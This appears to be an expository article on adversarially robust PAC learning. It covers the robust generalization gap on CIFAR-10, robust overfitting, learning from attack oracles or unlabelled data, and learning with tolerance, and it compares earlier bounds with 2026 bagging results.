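| Worst distribution, realizable, before constants | 100 million | 100 million |

Ordinary learning on the worst distribution already needs so many samples that corruption can raise the number by at most a constant factor. It needs far fewer on the Gaussian distribution, so robustness can raise the number by a much larger factor there. Even so, √p is much smaller than the p + 1 that the worst-case bound for linear classifiers allows.

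The comparison also shows two different reasons why robust learning can fail. In the class with private errors, the training data contain enough information, but robust ERM may choose a bad hypothesis, and a majority vote solves the problem. In the Gaussian model, linear classifiers have uniform convergence and robust ERM meets its worst-case guarantee, but a small sample does not contain enough information about θ, so voting can't help.

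### The gap on CIFAR-10

Schmidt and colleagues began their paper with an experiment on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They adversarially trained a wide residual network, a large image classifier, against corruptions in an ℓ∞ ball. They found corrupted images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the loss and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves.

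Schmidt and colleagues' network classified almost all the corrupted training images correctly, but only 47% of the corrupted test images. Yin and colleagues report training and test accuracies of about 96% and 47% on corrupted images for the same kind of training. On clean test images, Schmidt and colleagues' network was about 87% accurate. (Their paper calls this figure the error, but the context shows it is the accuracy.) The network's gap between training and test accuracy was therefore at most 13 percentage points on clean images, compared with about 50 on corrupted ones. On MNIST, accuracy on corrupted test images was around 90%, close to the accuracy on corrupted training images.

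The CIFAR-10 gap is too large to come from chance differences between images. The test set has 10,000 images, so by Hoeffding's inequality the measured accuracy against a fixed attack is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. The extra term in the Rademacher bound doesn't explain the gap either, since it was only about 6% of the ordinary complexity for images of this size.

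To test whether more data would help, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Every subset had equal numbers of images from each class, and larger subsets contained the smaller ones. They trained with several values of r and, for each subset and test radius, kept the best result over all training radii and network sizes. Robust learning needed substantially more images than ordinary learning to reach any given test accuracy. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show that ordinary accuracy levels off well before robust accuracy does.

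These experiments fit the Gaussian model's prediction that learning to classify robustly can take more data than learning to classify uncorrupted inputs from the same distribution. They don't test the model's lower bound, which covers every possible learner, because a better training method might need fewer images. They also don't test the 2026 theorems, which concern the worst distribution.

The measurements also depend on the attack. PGD may miss a corruption that would fool the network, so a robust accuracy of 47% against PGD is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For the same reason, a network that resists PGD on 96% of its training images may have an empirical robust risk above 4%, so adversarial training only approximates robust ERM.

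### Robust overfitting and more data

Longer adversarial training can worsen a network's performance on corrupted test images even as the robust training loss keeps falling. Hanneke and Shaeiri credit this finding, known as robust overfitting, to a 2020 paper by Rice, Wong and Kolter. A designer can reduce the effect by checking robust accuracy on separate images during training and keeping the version of the network that does best.

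Theorems based on uniform convergence don't describe this behaviour, because they give the same guarantee to every hypothesis with the same training risk, however training reached it. They allow robust overfitting whenever the bound on the gap is large, as it is for these networks, but they don't predict when it will begin. The activation function also matters, and Hanneke and Shaeiri note that networks with smooth ones can do better under adversarial training than networks with ReLU.

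Larger training sets have improved robust accuracy. In 2024, Bartoldson and others enlarged the CIFAR-10 training data with computer-generated images and reached a robust accuracy of 74% against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They also estimated how accuracy grows with network size and with the amount and quality of the data, and their estimates level off at about 90%. After showing corrupted images to people, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some corruptions had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted.

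That last finding concerns the whole model's assumption that an input keeps its label whatever the adversary does. If a ball of radius r contains images that show something else, some of the remaining error may come from the choice of corruption set, and more data can't remove that part.

The rest of the gap may arise because the distribution needs more data for robust learning, as in the Gaussian model, or because training selects a poor network when better predictors are available, as in the class with private errors. A larger training set could help in either case, so scaling experiments can't easily distinguish between them. Overlap between the balls around the original training images is an unlikely cause, because for the pairs of CIFAR-10 classes that Bhagoji and colleagues examined, no two images from different classes had a corrupted version in common at a radius this small.

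Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would improve robust accuracy or reduce robust overfitting. Testing this might provide better evidence, because no vote can make up for a sample that contains too little information. A large improvement would therefore mean that the training images contained information that a single network had not used.

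## When the corruption set is unknown, or labels are scarce

Every learner so far is given the corruption sets of its training inputs, and the 2026 learners also rely on robust ERM. Designers often have less to work with. People who train image classifiers, for instance, usually have an attack program such as PGD, not a description of every image that would look the same to a human. Unlabelled e-mail is easy to collect, but labels are scarce because someone has to read each message. Learning is still possible in such cases, with drawbacks that depend on what is missing.

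### Learning from successful attacks

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, give the learner access to a perfect attack instead of a description of the corruption sets. The learner submits a predictor and a labelled example, and the attack either returns a corrupted version of the example that the predictor gets wrong or certifies that none exists. To cover several kinds of corruption, a designer can write a separate attack for each and run them in turn.

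Their simplest scheme is for the realizable case and uses an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates its predictor after each mistake:

1. Attack the current predictor on each training example in turn.
2. Whenever an attack succeeds, give the online learner the version it found, with the original label, and continue with the corrected predictor.
3. Stop after a complete pass in which no attack succeeds.

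The scheme stops if the online learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. Some hypothesis in H labels every version correctly, so the relevant limit is the Littlestone dimension of H, written L here. In each round of the game that defines L, an opponent shows the learner an input, waits for its prediction and declares it wrong. The opponent must keep all the declared labels consistent with some hypothesis in H. L is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. Equivalently, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which every path of labels fits some hypothesis in H.

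With a class of 1,024 cut-off filters, the opponent can always ask about the middle of the remaining range, and either answer leaves half of the cut-offs. It can therefore force ten mistakes, so L = 10, although d = 1. If the cut-off can be any real number, the halving never ends and L is infinite.

With at most L corrections, the scheme makes at most L + 1 passes over the n training examples, or n(L + 1) calls to the attack. The final predictor depends on at most L examples, so by a compression argument, about (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 examples and 1,100 calls, ignoring constants and the δ term.

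A more complicated learner uses this scheme in place of robust ERM inside the 2019 boosting method. It needs about d·d*²/ε examples regardless of L, but its number of calls grows like 2^(d²·d*²)·L, ignoring logarithmic factors. When no hypothesis is perfect, coming within ε of the best one can take 2ⁿ·L calls.

The number of calls must depend on L. Suppose a positive input lies at 1, a negative one lies at 0, and a hidden point lies between them. The adversary can move the positive input anywhere above the hidden point and the negative input anywhere below it. The learner has to find the hidden point, but each attack reveals only one misclassified version, which may be the least informative one. Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from a perfect attack exactly when L is finite, even if the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs. This rules out linear classifiers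 with arbitrary real weights, even though their VC dimension is only p + 1. An earlier algorithm for linear classifiers avoids this problem because its number of calls can depend on the bits of precision.

### When the attack can miss

A learner with only an imperfect attack, such as PGD, can still bound the probability that this particular attack succeeds. The learner attacks its current predictor on fresh examples, corrects the predictor after each success, and returns the first predictor for which the attack fails on enough examples in a row.

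There are at most L + 1 predictors to test. If the attack fools a predictor with probability above ε, the predictor survives s attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)^s. For L = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 52 attempts per predictor are enough, so the learner uses at most 572 examples. This assumes that some hypothesis in H always survives the attack.

The guarantee covers only the attack used in training, because the learner never sees the corrupted inputs that this attack misses. If the attack only respells words, a filter that fails when a sender deletes a word will still pass every test that uses the attack. PGD can also miss harmful corruptions because of the predictor's shape, for instance when the loss is flat around an input but high elsewhere in the ball. A stronger attack may then succeed on most inputs.

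A filter that keeps learning after its release has a better guarantee. If the designer finds out about every successful attack and the message's true label, and some hypothesis in H correctly labels every version of every message, attackers can succeed at most L times in total, even if they change their methods.

### When only an ordinary learner is available

The game algorithm for finite k needs only ordinary ERM. The 2020 reduction by Montasser and colleagues requires even less, since it works with any ordinary PAC learner whose predictors form a class of finite VC dimension. It assumes that the learner has the full list of corrupted versions of each training input and that the problem is realizable.

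A PAC learner promises only to be right on most of the data, while the adversary needs just one version that it gets wrong. The reduction closes this gap by boosting, as the 2019 learner did, but at two levels:

- The inner loop takes a small set of training examples and boosts the ordinary learner on all their versions, until a majority vote is right on every one. This does the work of robust ERM.
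- The outer loop boosts the votes from the inner loop on all versions of the full training set, and thins the result to a small number of voters.

Each loop takes a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the total number of versions, so the total number of calls is of order (log n + log k)², plus log(1/δ). For 1,000 messages with 100 versions each, the squared logarithm is about 130. The proof uses a constant of 112 for each loop, which raises this to about 1.7 million.

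A single loop would be enough to remove all robust errors on the training set. The outer loop helps the result generalise by making it a compression scheme, like the 2019 learner. The number of examples needed is then about d·d*²/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on k, where d and d* describe the class of predictors that the ordinary learner can return.

Some problems require at least log k / log(2/ε) calls, where k is the number of versions of each input. In the construction that proves this, each new predictor corrects all but a fraction ε/2 of the previous one's errors on those versions. After T calls, about k·(ε/2)^T errors remain, and the adversary needs only one to succeed. For colour images with about 10⁹²⁵ versions each, the bound is about 711 calls when ε = 0.1. If the corruption set is infinite, no fixed number of calls is enough in general.

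A designer who has neither the list of versions nor an online learner is much worse off. With only a perfect attack and an ordinary ERM routine, the learner may have to call the attack k times.

### When most of the data has no labels

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, give the learner the corruption sets, a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs from the same distribution. The number of labels the learner needs depends on a dimension d_ρ, the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way while giving all versions of each input the same label. This dimension is never larger than d, and it equals d when ρ(x) = {x}.

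The values of d and d_ρ can be very different. For linear classifiers on the unit ball, with corruptions of Euclidean length up to r, d grows with the number of features, while d_ρ stays at about 1/r². With r = 0.1, d_ρ is about 100 however many features there are.

In a more extreme example, labels are useless. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of messages like the lottery spam and the school's raffle message. Senders can shorten both messages in a pair to the same text, such as "Claim your prize", and can turn that text back into either message. Every filter in H labels the longer messages correctly, and the filters differ only on the shortened ones. No two filters robustly give the same message different labels, so d_ρ = 0. If only one message from each pair arrives, the learner has to find out which, and it needs messages but not labels to do so. If the pairs are equally likely, about 1,600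 unlabelled messages bring the expected robust risk down to 0.1.

The general algorithm for the realizable case has four steps:

1. Treat each hypothesis as undefined on any input whose versions it labels inconsistently. The resulting partial class has VC dimension d_ρ.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn a predictor h₁ for this class with ordinary error at most ε/3.
3. Label all the unlabelled inputs with h₁.
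4. Run an agnostic robust learner for H on these inputs.

Although h₁ has few ordinary errors, an adversary may be able to fool it on most inputs, so the learner uses it only to supply labels. On those labels, the best hypothesis in H has robust risk of at most ε/3. The robust learner adds at most another ε/3, and the mistakes in the labels add ε/3.

The algorithm needs d_ρ/ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, and as many unlabelled examples as a supervised robust learner would need labelled ones. No algorithm can succeed with fewer than order d_ρ/ε labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data. In ordinary learning, unlabelled data gives no comparable reduction in the number of labels needed in the worst case.

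The saving is less clear in the agnostic case. If the best hypothesis has robust risk η, the labels from h₁ are wrong on up to η + ε/3 of inputs. This error counts twice, once when the robust learner trains on the labels and once when we compare its output with the true labels, so the guaranteed robust risk is at most 3η + ε. For η = 0.08 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.34 instead of the usual 0.18. Reaching η + ε takes a number of labels at least proportional to the robust shattering dimension divided by ε², which can be far larger than d_ρ/ε². Attias and colleagues also show that, for some classes, a learner with only about d_ρ/ε² labels can't guarantee a multiple of η much below 3/2.

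### Competing against a slightly stronger adversary

A designer who chooses r = 8/255 for images would probably find 9/255 equally acceptable. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) uses this freedom to make learning easier. It compares the learner's robust risk at radius r with that of the best hypothesis at radius (1 + γ)r.

Their first method resembles randomised smoothing. It moves each training input to a random point within distance (1 + γ)r, runs ordinary ERM once, and gives each test input the label that the ERM hypothesis assigns to most points within distance γr. If the hypothesis is wrong on a small enough part of the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x, it can't be wrong on most of any ball of radius γr inside it. In p dimensions, the small ball fills a fraction (1 + 1/γ)^(−p) of the large one, so ERM has to be far more accurate than the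 final predictor. The number of examples needed therefore grows by a factor of about 3·(1 + 1/γ)^p. For γ = 0.5, the factor is 27 in two dimensions and about 177,000 in ten.

Without tolerance, this method can fail completely. Suppose the inputs lie at −1 and +1 with different labels, and the adversary can move each by any distance less than 1. The only robust cut-off is exactly 0, and the method has no chance of identifying it from random points.

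In the same paper, a compression scheme reduces the factor to about p·log(1 + 1/γ). Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, achieve almost the same rate by running robust ERM once with the larger radius and smoothing its output. If the smoothed predictor errs at some version z, the hypothesis is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. Any error region this large must contain one of about d·(1 + 1/γ)^p fixed points in the large ball. The learner therefore only has to be right on finitely many versions, and the d·log k bound gives a realizable requirement of

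d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/γ)) / ε

up to further logarithms. The fixed points appear only in the proof, so the learner doesn't have to find them. The smoothing step is necessary, because Ashtiani and colleagues construct a class with d = 1 that no proper learner can learn even with tolerance.

### What the 2026 results change

Bagging reduces the data or computation needed in all four settings, but each setting still has its own lower bounds. The table covers the realizable case and omits constants, logarithms and the δ term from the example counts.

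| What the learner has | Earlier result | With the 2026 results | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack | 2^(d²·d*²)·L calls | L times a polynomial in d and d* | L must be finite |
| Ordinary PAC learner | d·d*²/ε examples | d·d*/ε examples | at least order log k calls |
| Unlabelled data | d·d*/ε unlabelled | d/ε unlabelled | d_ρ/ε labelled |
| Tolerance γ | d·p·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε examples | d/ε, without tolerance | no proper learner in general |

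Montasser points out that bagging improves the bound for perfect attacks. Bagging calls robust ERM only about d* times, and the correction scheme can carry out each call. If the online learner's predictors all belong to H, the total is about d*·n·L attacks. For d = d* = L = 10 and n = 100, that is 10,000 attacks, whereas the earlier bound has a factor of 2^10,000. The improvement applies only to perfect attacks in the realizable case. Montasser's agnostic method must first find the largest part of the sample on which some hypothesis is robustly correct, and the 2021 method may need 2ⁿ·L attacks for that step.

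The figure for ordinary PAC learners comes from a short calculation that neither paper includes. The inner loop returns votes among about d* predictors, and the class of such votes has VC dimension of order d·d*·log d*. Bagging these votes therefore needs about d·d*/ε examples instead of d·d*²/ε. If the black box is an ERM routine, one call on the list of all versions already performs robust ERM in the realizable case. Then d/ε examples and about d* calls are enough for any finite k. The log k lower bound doesn't apply because it relies on a black box whose output still makes a few mistakes.

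Using Hanneke and Shaeiri's first-order bound in step 4 reduces the number of unlabelled inputs needed. The best hypothesis has a robust risk of at most ε/3 on the labels from h₁, and at such a low risk their learner needs only about d/ε inputs. The number of labelled examples needed and the factor of three in the agnostic guarantee stay the same.

Tolerance no longer saves data in general, but it still saves computation. The 2025 learner calls robust ERM once, while bagging may need about d* calls. The 2025 learner also outputs a smoothed version of a single hypothesis, which is simpler than bagging's vote among many.
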